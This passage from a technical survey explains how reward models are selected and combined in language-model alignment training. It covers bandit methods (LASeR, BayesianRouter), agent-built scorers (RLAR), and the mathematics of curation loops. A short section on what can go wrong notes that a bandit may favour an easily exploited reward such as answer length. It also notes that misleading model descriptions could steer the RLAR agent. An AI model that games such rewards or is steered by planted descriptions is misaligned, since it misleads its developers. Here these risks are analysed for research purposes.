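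Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, applied this idea to text generation. Each machine, or arm, was an automatic measure of text quality. The language model trained on one measure for a while, and the bandit's reward was the average of all the measures on held-out examples. The bandit therefore received little reward for choosing a measure if training on it improved only that measure's score.

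In LASeR, the arms are reward models. For each batch of 16 prompts, the method works as follows:

1. The language model in training turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the context, c.
2. The bandit uses c to choose a reward model.
3. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the scores determine the preferred and rejected answers in ten pairs.
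4. The language model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, the method from Rafailov and colleagues. The bandit's payout is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when training has clearly raised the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. Nguyen and colleagues treat a low loss as a sign that the reward model gave informative and consistent rankings.

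The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c).

The first term is the predicted payout, with weights θₖ fitted to the earlier payouts from reward model k. The second is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by α, with the same form as the uncertainty in a Bayesian output layer. The matrix Aₖ starts as the identity matrix and grows by ccᵀ each time the bandit uses reward model k, so the bonus shrinks as the bandit uses k on similar batches.

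Suppose α = 1, the estimates start at zero, and the context for every mathematics batch is the single number 1. Reward model A has scored eight such batches with an average payout of 0.6, which gives a prediction of 0.53 and a bonus of 0.33, for a total of 0.87. Reward model B has scored one batch with a payout of 0.5, which gives a prediction of 0.25 and a bonus of 0.71, for a total of 0.96. LinUCB chooses B. If B's payouts stay at 0.5, LinUCB chooses it for three batches in a row before its shrinking bonus brings its total below A's.

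The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B with four chat models, each of about 7 billion parameters, as the reward models. Each chat model scored an answer by the log-probability it assigned to that answer. The table gives average accuracy on commonsense questions, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% |
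| Average of the four scores | 73.7% |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.7% |
| Reward model ranked highest on a leaderboard | 74.9% |
| Best single reward model in hindsight | 75.1% |
| Only the pairs with most agreement | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

LASeR beat the best single reward model by 1.2 points and averaging the models' scores by 2.7. But choosing a model at random also beat averaging, by 1.1 points, so a good part of LASeR's lead over averaging didn't depend on choosing well. Random choice needed 25 rounds of training instead of 10. Averaging is also a weak baseline, because log-probabilities from different models may not share a scale. Keeping the pairs on which the models agreed most avoids that problem and came within a point of LASeR.

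Matching reward models to prompts mattered little on these tasks. Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts and tracks only past rewards, reached 76.4%. Matching may matter more when the prompts are more varied. On WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, the bandit used one reward model, Qwen, for about half of the mathematics prompts and favoured two others for creative writing. A GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on averaged scores 72.7% of the time, and to one trained on the leaderboard's top reward model 56.3% of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter language model and reward models of similar size, the win rate against training on the top reward model was 54.4%.

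Choosing a reward model adds about a second to a training step that takes over half a minute. On GSM8K, training with averaged scores took about twice as long as training with LASeR.

### Starting from known strengths

LASeR starts with no information about the reward models and chooses one for each batch. Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter starts from human-labelled data and chooses one for each pair of answers.

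Before alignment training, every reward model judges about 50,000 labelled pairs of answers, and its right and wrong choices are recorded. A small language model turns each prompt and its two answers into a list of numbers, h, and each reward model n has its own list of weights, Eₙ. Whenever one reward model was right about a pair and another was wrong, training raises the score h·Eₙ of the first relative to the second. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward models as the competitors. A second output predicts whether each reward model is right, so that training can also use the pairs on which all the reward models did equally well.

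The router models the payout from reward model n as h·wₙ plus noise with variance σ² = 1. The weights wₙ are unknown, so the router keeps a normal distribution over them, with mean μₙ and covariance matrix Σₙ. Before any payouts arrive, this distribution (the prior) has mean Eₙ and a variance of 0.02 for each weight.

For each new pair, the router draws one set of weights from each reward model's distribution and uses the reward model with the highest h·wₙ, a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose h is the single number 1, and two reward models' weights have means of 0.7 and 0.6, each with a variance of 0.02. The second has a 31% chance of producing the higher draw, so the router keeps testing it, but less often than the first.

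The chosen reward model decides which answer is better, the language model trains on that decision, and the router updates the distribution:

new Σₙ = [Σₙ⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ hhᵀ]⁻¹,

new μₙ = new Σₙ · [Σₙ⁻¹μₙ + (1/σ²) Σ r̂h].

The sums in the brackets run over the pairs that reward model n has just judged, and r̂ is the bandit reward for each pair. As in LASeR, this reward is computed from the training loss. Here it is the batch's average loss minus the pair's loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

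With h equal to 1, a prior variance of 0.02 carries as much weight as 50 payouts. If the prior mean is 0.7 and the next 50 payouts average 0.5, the new mean is 0.6 and the variance falls to 0.01. In the earlier example, the chance of selecting the weaker reward model would fall from 31% to 16% after 150 payouts for each model, if the means stayed the same.

One weakness is that the prior and the payouts can be on different scales. Bradley–Terry scores can be any size, while payouts never exceed 1. If two reward models started with scores of 4 and 3, payouts would lower the first model's score until the router switched to the second, however good the first model was.

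Wu and Lu trained a version of Llama 3 using the four small reward models. In the table, the AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard columns show how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The other two columns show accuracy.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 67.6% | 54.3% |
| Best single reward model on each test | 61.9% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
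| Majority vote of all four | 60.8% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
| Random choice | 58.4% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| LASeR | 60.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

BayesianRouter beat the best single reward model by 0.4 to 1.4 points and the majority vote by 0.7 to 2.8 points. These margins are small. On GSM8K, it solved about 15 more of the 1,319 problems than the best single reward model did.

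LASeR and random choice both did worse than the majority vote on every test. In the LASeR experiments, however, random choice had beaten the averaged ensemble. A vote ignores the scale of the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

In a timing test with eight reward models of up to 32 billion parameters, BayesianRouter was faster than majority voting or using the slowest reward model alone. It was slower than using the fastest reward model alone, and slightly slower than LASeR.

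### Letting an agent choose or build the reward

A bandit can choose only among the reward models that the developer supplies. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a language model that reads the prompt and decides which extra checks the answer needs, such as a fact-check or a program that tests the answer's length. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets a language-model agent add new scorers.

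The agent, which runs on GPT-5, starts with a library of one general reward model. For each prompt, it decides whether the library has a suitable scorer. If so, it selects one by comparing the task with the scorers' descriptions. If not, it can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, download it and write the code to run it. It can also plan up to five programmed checks, such as running submitted code against tests, and write the best one.

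New scorers must pass an automated check before they enter the library. The agent wrote 118 programs, and 112 of them ran and returned a number, though this doesn't show that they measured the right thing. The agent also found 21 reward models online and got 10 of them working.

Feng and colleagues trained two language models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat. The table shows the average score out of 100 on nine benchmarks.

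| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single open reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Rewards assigned to tasks by hand | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Much of RLAR's lead for Qwen3-8B comes from formatting. With three of the four open reward models, the trained model scored zero on GSM8K because it put every final answer in the format of another mathematics dataset. When GSM8K is left out of the comparison, RLAR's lead over the best open reward model falls from 8.1 points to 1.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lead falls from 7.7 points to 4.1.

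RLAR was also cheaper than using GPT-5 as the judge. A full training run used 23.7 million tokens of paid model calls and 72 GPU-hours with RLAR, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours with GPT-5.

Choosing scorers at random from the finished library lowered almost every score, so the selection mattered. It is less clear which scorers contributed most. Learned reward models received 96.4% of the agent's calls, and the general one from the original library received 52.5%. Yet removing the programmed checks, which the agent rarely called, sharply reduced the mathematics and coding scores.

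None of these training runs used an averaged ensemble. To compare against one, the researchers took 400 prompts from the RewardBench 2 test, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and the recorded scores of the 50 top-ranked reward models among those that output a number. A method passed if a Bradley–Terry choice among the four answers would pick the good one more than half the time.

| Method | Prompts passed |
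|---|---|
| One reward model, chosen at random | 78.4% |
| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top 2 | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.9% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.5% |
| One reward model, chosen by an agent using GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| One reward model, chosen perfectly | 93.5% |

Averaging all 50 reward models did much worse than picking one at random. The lower-ranked ones are less accurate, but that only partly explains a result so far below the random choice. The averages used raw scores, so a reward model with a large scale could outweigh many others. The test also requires the good answer to lead by a clear margin, not just rank first. If the three worse answers tie, the good answer must score at least log 3 ≈ 1.1 points higher, and averaging in reward models with a narrow range of scores can shrink a correct lead below that. The result is a good reason not to average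 raw scores from many unrelated reward models, but it isn't evidence against ensembles whose members share a scale, such as those of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### What can go wrong

Wu and Lu found that the training loss is a poor guide to whether a reward model is right. They replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs and counted how often the reward model each method chose agreed with the label. Random choice was right 84.5% of the time, LASeR 85.5%, and BayesianRouter without its offline stage 85.7%. The offline stage alone reached 87.9% and the full method 88.2%, so almost all of the improvement came from the human labels used in the offline stage. The best single reward model reached 87.7%.

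The loss does contain some useful information. When the reward for a choice depended on whether the chosen reward model's loss was below the average for all four on the same pair, the version without the offline stage rose to 87.7%. But this requires running all four reward models, which removes the saving from running only one.

More accurate feedback doesn't always help either. When Nguyen and colleagues based the bandit's reward on whether the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong, LASeR's average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.9%, perhaps because this reward is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. They also warn, but didn't test, that a bandit may unfairly favour a reward model built from the same model that is being trained.

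Early luck can also lead an algorithm to keep choosing the same reward model. Wu and Lu observed that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches, probably because it had little feedback on each and the contexts were similar. LASeR, however, kept using different reward models for different kinds of WildChat prompts. Each batch in those runs contained only one kind of prompt, which may have made the differences easier to learn. Thompson sampling is less likely to settle on one model too early, but a strong, mistaken prior could have the same effect.

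A bandit that learns from the training loss may also favour the reward that is easiest to exploit. If one reward model mostly responds to length, the language model quickly learns to write longer answers, the loss falls, and the bandit chooses that reward model again. LASeR's accuracy fell by only 0.55 points when the researchers added random noise to the scores, compared with 1.6 points for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. But this resistance to noise does not protect against a preference for length, which is consistent and therefore easy to learn, unlike the inconsistent rankings that random noise produces.

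None of the bandit experiments measured this danger, so it remains hypothetical. In the closest observation, Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that favours fast-improving rewards, and their model ended up less accurate on mathematics than before training.

RLAR avoids this feedback loop because its agent chooses from descriptions and doesn't learn from training results. For the same reason, the agent can't correct a bad choice when training goes badly. Feng and colleagues found that some descriptions on Hugging Face contain outdated claims. They warn that someone could write a misleading description to get the agent to choose a model, though they haven't observed such an attack.

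All three methods work best when the reward models are substitutes for one another. If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, a bandit could select the safety model too rarely because training on helpfulness produces a lower loss. If the reward models represent different groups of users, the bandit could most often select the model for the group whose preferences are easiest to learn. Drawing a reward model at random with fixed weights lets the developer set each group's share in advance.

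## The output distribution after one round of selection

If chance picks between two rewards with a sampling weight of 0.5, each reward governs about half of the selections, but which outputs survive also depends on how each selection works. In the slow laptop example, suppose the base model is equally likely to produce a short answer (A), a long one (B) or one of medium length (C). The first group's reward model gives them scores of r₁ = (3, 0, 2), and the second group's gives r₂ = (0, 3, 2). With equal weights, β = 1 and a large pool of candidates for each selection, C makes up 26% of the outputs if chance picks the reward each time, and 45% if the developer averages the scores first. These and all later percentages for A, B and C are calculated from formulas, not measured in experiments.

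### From a pool of candidates to a distribution

Falahati and colleagues analyse a procedure in which a model generates K candidates independently. The procedure then picks a reward at random, r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, regardless of the candidates. It selects one candidate by a Bradley–Terry choice under that reward, and the next model trains on the selected candidates. Falahati and colleagues assume that this model reproduces the distribution of the selected candidates exactly.

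The one-reward case comes from Ferbach and colleagues. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x. The first candidate is x with probability p(x), and it then survives with a probability that depends on its K − 1 rivals. The same is true of every other position in the pool, so the probability that the survivor is x is K times as large. It equals p(x) · H(x), where

H(x) = E[K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K)))]

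and the average is over the rivals x₂ to x_K. H is the finite-pool weight. An output with H above 1 becomes more common, and one with H below 1 becomes rarer.

With K = 2 and reward r₁, answer A survives 50% of the time against another A, 95% against B and 73% against C. These rates average 73%, so H(A) = 2 × 0.73 = 1.46, and A's share rises from 0.33 to 0.49.

The fraction in the formula is always below 1, so H is always below K. This limit matters most for rare outputs. If the model produces an answer once in 1,000 attempts and that answer scores 10 points above all the others, the exponential tilt with β = 1 would raise its probability to 96%. Selection from pools of 10 can't raise it above 1%, because 99% of the pools don't contain it. For this reason, Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation.

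As K grows, the average of exp(r) within the pool settles at its average over the whole model, Z = E[exp(r)], and H(x) approaches exp(r(x))/Z. The survivors then follow the exponential tilt. Falahati and colleagues extend both results to a drawn reward by averaging over the draw:

p_new(x) = p(x) · [q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x)],

which for large K becomes

p_new(x) = q · p(x) exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · p(x) exp(r₂(x))/Z₂.

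This distribution is a mixture of two exponential tilts with weights q and 1 − q. For M rewards, the sum has M terms with weights q₁ to q_M. In the example, the tilt by r₁ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26, and the tilt by r₂ gives them 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26. Mixing the two equally gives 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.

The derivation requires the developer to draw a reward separately for each selection. If the developer draws once and uses that reward for the whole round, that round's training set follows only that reward's tilt, and the mixture describes only the average over many possible rounds.

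### How large the pool has to be

The large-pool formula can be misleading for pools of the size developers use. The table gives the survivors' distribution when r₁ or r₂ is picked at random with equal probability.

| Candidates per selection | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Large-pool limit | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

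The compromise answer, C, becomes more common after selection between two candidates and less common after selection among ten. In a pair, C usually beats the answer that the drawn reward scores lowest and sometimes beats the one it scores highest, so C is selected 55% of the time on average. A is selected 73% of the time under r₁ but only 22% under r₂, an average of 48%. A larger pool nearly always contains the drawn reward's highest-scoring answer, so C is nearly always compared with it. With four candidates, the number that Midjourney offers its users, the two effects almost cancel.

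*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining error for a single reward. The KL divergence between the tilt and the survivors' distribution is at most log(1 + V/K), where K is the number of candidates and V is the variance of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs, divided by the square of its mean. For both r₁ and r₂, V is 0.70, so the divergence is at most 0.07 with 10 candidates and 0.007 with 100. The same limits apply to the mixture because KL divergence is convex: if two pairs of distributions are mixed in the same proportions, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the weighted average of the pairs' divergences.

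The pool must be much larger when scores are widely spread. At β = 1, the worst-case V is about 4.5 when the scores span 3 points and about 5,500 when they span 10. In practice, much smaller pools than the worst case implies can be enough. When Falahati and colleagues varied the pool size in a 20-round simulation, pools of 256 or more gave nearly identical results, while pools of 16 or 32 raised the average reward more slowly.

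Developers can also make the selection stricter or looser. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes the same selection rule with a temperature β, which amounts to replacing exp(r) with exp(r/β). When β is very large, the choice is random, and when β is close to zero, the highest-scoring candidate is always chosen. Strict selection makes the difference between drawing one reward and averaging the rewards extreme. Suppose the developer always keeps the best of 10 candidates. Under a drawn reward, C is chosen only when that reward's favourite is missing from the pool, which happens about 2% of the time. Under the averaged reward, C is the favourite, so it is chosen whenever it is in the pool, which is 98% of the time.

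### A mixture of tilts and the tilt of an average

Averaging the rewards before the tilt multiplies each output's base probability by exp(q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₂). Up to rescaling, this gives the r₁-tilted distribution raised to the power q times the r₂-tilted distribution raised to the power 1 − q, which is their weighted geometric mean. Drawing a reward for each selection instead gives their weighted arithmetic mean. Falahati and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their formula.

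The arithmetic mean of two numbers stays fairly high if either is high, while the geometric mean is low if either is low. The two tilts give A probabilities of 0.71 and 0.04, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.37 and a geometric mean of 0.16 (calculated before rounding). Both tilts give C a probability of 0.26, so both means are 0.26. The geometric means of the three answers add up to 0.57, and rescaling them to add up to one raises C to 0.45 and A and B to 0.27 each.

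The same argument applies to any output that has equal probability under both tilts. Drawing leaves that probability unchanged for every q. Averaging either raises it or leaves it unchanged, because normalizing divides by the sum of the two distributions' weighted geometric means, which is at most one.

The cautious rules from reward ensembles favor C even more. The soft worst case, r_low, gives A and B effective rewards of 0.64 each, and the minimum gives them 0. Both rules leave C at 2. The next table shows C's share of the outputs under each rule; A and B split the rest equally.

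| β | One reward drawn per selection | Average | Soft worst case | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

At β = 4, the model stays close to the base model, and the first three rules give nearly the same output distribution. At β = 0.25, drawing a reward almost eliminates the medium-length answer, while all three ways of merging the scores make it the most common answer.

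The weights also affect the two procedures differently. If r₁ has a weight of 0.9, C's share is still 0.26 under drawing, and it is 0.31 under averaging. B, the answer that only the smaller group wants, has a share of 0.10 under drawing and 0.06 under averaging. The gap for B widens with a smaller β. At β = 0.25, B's share is still 0.10 under drawing but less than 0.0001 under averaging.

### When a random draw matters

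Chance can also pick the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the system draws r₁ or r₂, and the algorithm receives only the resulting number. In this case, a hidden draw doesn't produce a mixture. Over many draws, A earns an average of 1.5 and C always earns 2, and the expected objective is

E[q · r₁(y) + (1 − q) · r₂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

This is the objective for the averaged reward. The draws make individual updates noisier but leave the optimum at the tilt of the average, with C at 0.45. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for plain policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning, in which each answer's effect on the model is proportional to its reward. Adding the KL penalty doesn't change the argument, because the penalty doesn't depend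 on the rewards.

Curation gives a different result because a candidate's chance of survival isn't proportional to its reward. It depends on the exponential of the candidate's score and on the scores of its rivals, so averaging the chances under r₁ and r₂ gives different values from calculating them once from the average score. In a pool with one copy of each answer, C survives 26% of the time under either reward but would survive 45% of the time under their average. The model is trained only on the survivors, with no record of which reward selected them, so it learns the mixture of the two survival distributions.

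A reinforcement-learning system can also produce the mixture if the prompt includes the result of the draw, for example as a label for the user's group. The best output distribution is then the tilt by r₁ for the first label and the tilt by r₂ for the second. When the answers are pooled across labels, their distribution is the mixture, in which C has probability 0.26.

The collected outputs then look the same as after curation with a hidden draw, but the mix of answers each user gets is different. A model that knows the label gives the short answer 71% of the time to users who want it, and the average reward across both groups is 2.64. A model trained on curated answers without labels gives every user the short answer 37% of the time and the long one 37% of the time. Its average reward is 1.63, slightly below the 1.73 for the tilt of the average.

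These differences also affect the training objective. A distribution's value is below the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from the optimal tilt. When the draw is hidden from the model, the tilt of the average is optimal, with a value of 1.70, and the mixture's value is 0.08 lower. When the model knows the draw, the best value is 2.25.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a learner that must sample from the tilt by an unknown reward and receives noisy scores for the outputs it tries. In each round, the learner draws one reward function from its current beliefs and samples an output from that function's tilt. Before the draw, the output's distribution is a mixture of tilts, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each reward. As scores accumulate, the beliefs usually narrow and the mixture approaches a single tilt. In standard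 settings with a fixed β, the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If two groups of users want different answers, more data wouldn't remove the mixture, because both groups' rewards are correct.

### Normalisation within groups

The argument about hidden draws in reinforcement learning assumes that the algorithm uses the rewards unchanged. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the advantage is no longer linear in the rewards. If training picks one reward at random for each group of answers, the expected advantage is a weighted sum of separately normalised scores, as in GDPO, and each reward's weight changes with the answers in the group.

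Doubling r₁ to (6, 0, 4) changes the averaged reward to (3, 1.5, 3), so plain policy-gradient training favours A and C equally. In a GRPO group with one copy of each answer, dividing each reward by its standard deviation undoes the doubling. The expected advantages are 0.22 for C and −0.11 each for A and B, so training favours C alone.

GRPO doesn't produce the mixture either, because it still adds the two rewards' signals for each answer. In this group it makes C more likely, whereas curation from a large pool makes C less likely. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which makes the tilt of the average the target again. Subtracting the group's mean isn't a problem, because it doesn't change the expected direction of the update.

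### Averaging before or after rescaling

Another procedure also leads to a mixture of tilts, but with different weights. The optimistic reward r_high, which Hahami and colleagues derive for uncertain rewards, averages the factors exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₂/β) for each output and only then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Writing Zᵢ for the base model's average of exp(rᵢ/β), the result is

[q · p(x) exp(r₁(x)/β) + (1 − q) · p(x) exp(r₂(x)/β)] / [q · Z₁ + (1 − q) · Z₂].

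The first term in the numerator equals q · Z₁ times the tilt by r₁, and the second equals (1 − q) · Z₂ times the tilt by r₂. The tilt by r₁ therefore has a weight of

q · Z₁ / [q · Z₁ + (1 − q) · Z₂].

This step isn't in the paper by Hahami and colleagues, but it follows from their formula and the definition of the tilt. In the original example, Z₁ and Z₂ are both 9.5, so the two tilts have equal weight and C has probability 0.26, the same as when a reward is picked at random for each selection. Doubling r₁ raises Z₁ to 153 and the weight on r₁'s tilt from 0.50 to 0.94.

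| Procedure after doubling r₁ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward drawn per selection | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Factors averaged before rescaling | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Drawing a reward for each selection means r₁ is used in half of the selections, however high the scores are, because every pool has exactly one survivor. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) contains the algebra for a single reward, in which Z multiplies the weight of every candidate in the pool by the same factor and so cancels. The doubling still raises A's share from 0.37 to 0.46, because A is selected more consistently when r₁ is used. The sampling weight q thus fixes a reward's share of the selections but not the share of the answer it scores highest.

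Adding a constant to one reward has no effect on drawing or averaging, because it cancels in both, but it affects the procedure that averages the factors first. If the developer adds 2 points to every r₁ score, the weight on r₁'s tilt rises to 0.88. Bradley–Terry training leaves this constant undetermined and lets it vary from prompt to prompt, so which group dominates could also vary arbitrarily between prompts.

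A small change in the code could accidentally cause this problem. Suppose a developer draws a reward for each candidate instead of for each pool, then makes a Bradley–Terry choice among the scores. Candidates scored by r₁ are then compared directly with candidates scored by r₂. In a large pool, an output's chance of survival is proportional to the average of its two factors, so the survivors follow the distribution with weights proportional to q · Z₁ and (1 − q) · Z₂. After the doubling, candidates scored by r₁ would make up half of the pool and 94% of the survivors.

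### Experimental comparisons

In the closest experimental comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small transformer to generate lists of whole numbers under two opposite rewards. The first gave 1 point if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixed list. The second reversed the signs, so the two rewards averaged to zero for every list. Ordinary policy-gradient training did no better than the untrained model, and adding a bonus for diversity didn't help.

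Curation with a drawn reward should behave differently, although the researchers didn't test it. If matching and opposite lists are equally likely initially, the two rewards have the same Z, and at β = 1 the mixture multiplies the probability of each consistent list by (e + 1/e)/2 ≈ 1.54 relative to a mixed list. Both kinds of consistent list would become more common, even though their average reward is zero.

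GX-Chen and colleagues tested another way to avoid the cancellation. Their method, ROSA, samples n answers, draws a reward at random and, in its main version, gives the whole set the score of its best answer. A set with one answer for each group therefore scores well whichever reward is drawn. On the number task, about half of the trained model's single attempts satisfied a given reward, and repeated attempts produced both kinds of list.

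The paper derives how the method's optimal output probabilities depend on the sampling weights when each reward gives 1 point to a different single answer and 0 to everything else. With two such rewards and sets of two answers, the probabilities equal the weights. With sets of five answers and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the optimal probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. Ordinary policy-gradient training would produce only the answer whose reward has the larger weight.

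Without a KL penalty, the same objective gives A, B and C a third of the outputs each when n = 2. When n = 8, C's share falls to 5%, because a set of eight can cover both groups without a compromise. Training on the average reward without a penalty would always produce C.

The researchers also trained a model on mathematics problems with four rewards, each of which gave a point only for a correct answer within its own range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems. A correct answer in any of the ranges earned the same average reward, so averaging didn't favour a compromise, but it also provided no incentive to keep the less common lengths.

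In another test, eight judges scored each answer to a mathematics problem. Each judge had a target answer, but only six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the model had no information about which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the average, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. ROSA also did better on problems from the 2025 AIME exam, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k favours models that spread their attempts over several answers, so this result doesn't show that a user who asks once would get a better answer.

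None of these experiments uses curation. The main experiments by Falahati and colleagues do, but they compare drawn rewards with a single reward, not an average. The LASeR and BayesianRouter experiments compared random choice with combined scores, but they measured accuracy and how often a judge preferred the answers, so they don't show whether the models learned a compromise or a mixture.

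## What repeated selection and retraining lead to

A model trained on curated outputs can generate the candidates for another round of curation. Some developers repeat this cycle deliberately, but it can also happen unplanned, as when later models train on the Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge. Small advantages in one round compound over many. In the slow laptop example, picking one reward at random for each selection nearly eliminates the medium-length answer (C) within ten rounds, while averaging the rewards makes C almost the only answer.

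### One reward

With one reward and a large pool of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the factor is exp(t · r), which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Under r₁ alone, the short answer's (A) share is 0.71 after one round, 0.88 after two, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after five. Later models can move far from the first one even though each stays fairly close to the one before it.

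For pools of any size K, the paper gives a minimum improvement per round:

E_new[exp(r)] ≥ E_old[exp(r)] + [(K − 1)/K] · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r\*),

where r\* is the highest reward the original model can reach and Var is the variance over the current model's outputs. As long as the outputs differ in reward, the average of exp(r) keeps rising. It can't rise forever, so the variance must shrink to zero. If the original model sometimes produces outputs with the top score, the loop ends with only those outputs, in their original proportions. Five answers tied for first place would all survive, while an answer scoring 0.01 less would eventually disappear.

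Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images, and curation kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images became more unequal with each round.

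### Adding real data

A developer can slow the drift by adding real data, or outputs from the original model, to every training set. If these make up a share α, then

p_new(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_curated(x),

where p_ref is the distribution of the added data. In the example, with r₁ alone, a large pool and equal numbers of A, B and C in the added data, the loop no longer ends with A alone. With α = 0.5 it settles at 0.60 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.23 for C, and with α = 0.1 it settles at 0.91, 0.04 and 0.05.

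Ferbach and colleagues prove that if α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the KL divergence from the added data stays below a fixed limit in every round. With four candidates, the limit is 1.39 when 80% of the training data is real and 0.41 when 90% is. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add that under the same condition the loop converges to a single distribution, whatever model it starts from. Each round shrinks the distance to that distribution by a factor of at least 1/[K(1 − α)].

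The condition requires more than 75% real data with four candidates, 90% with ten and 99% with 100. Yet for an infinitely large pool, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with any positive share of real data, provided that some of it has the top score. The high thresholds for finite pools may therefore come from the method of proof. It is not known whether the loop always converges below them. In an experiment by Ferbach and colleagues with two-thirds real images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

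Real data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Suppose two answers score 3 and 2.99. Without real data, the first eventually takes over, but if an error adds 0.02 to the second answer's score, the second takes over instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that when some outputs score almost as well as the best, even a tiny error can replace the final set of outputs with an entirely different one. With four candidates and 80% real data, errors of up to 0.1 in the rewards can change the share of any group of outputs by at most 10 percentage points, however long the loop runs.

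### A reward drawn for each selection

With one reward, only mixing in other data protects against collapse in these results. Falahati and colleagues study whether a second reward can also prevent it. They repeatedly apply the large-pool update for a drawn reward, which multiplies an output's probability by W, the average of exp(r₁)/Z₁ and exp(r₂)/Z₂ with sampling weights q and 1 − q. Z₁ and Z₂ are the current model's averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). They change from round to round, so the same output can become more likely in one round and less likely in another.

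The analysis follows two sets of outputs, called basins. The first basin contains every output that scores within a small margin ε of the best possible score under r₁, and the second does the same for r₂. The main assumptions are:

- The rewards are bounded, the two basins don't overlap, and the original model produces some outputs in each.
- Every output outside the basins loses probability in every round. Its multiplier W is never above some number ρ that is less than 1.
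- Outputs in one basin score clearly below the best under the other basin's reward. The gap is at least Δ₁ − ε for r₁ and Δ₂ − ε for r₂.

The first result follows directly from the second assumption. Each round, the total probability outside the basins falls to at most ρ times its previous value. If ρ is 0.8, at most about 1% of the original amount remains after 20 rounds.

How the basins divide the rest depends on leakage, the extent to which selection by one reward also favours outputs in the other's basin. The leakage factors are

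κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)) and κ₂ = exp(−(Δ₂ − 2ε)).

When r₁ governs a selection, an output in the second basin has at most κ₁ times the selection weight of an output in the first. Falahati and colleagues prove that if the first basin's share settles at a value a strictly between 0 and 1, then

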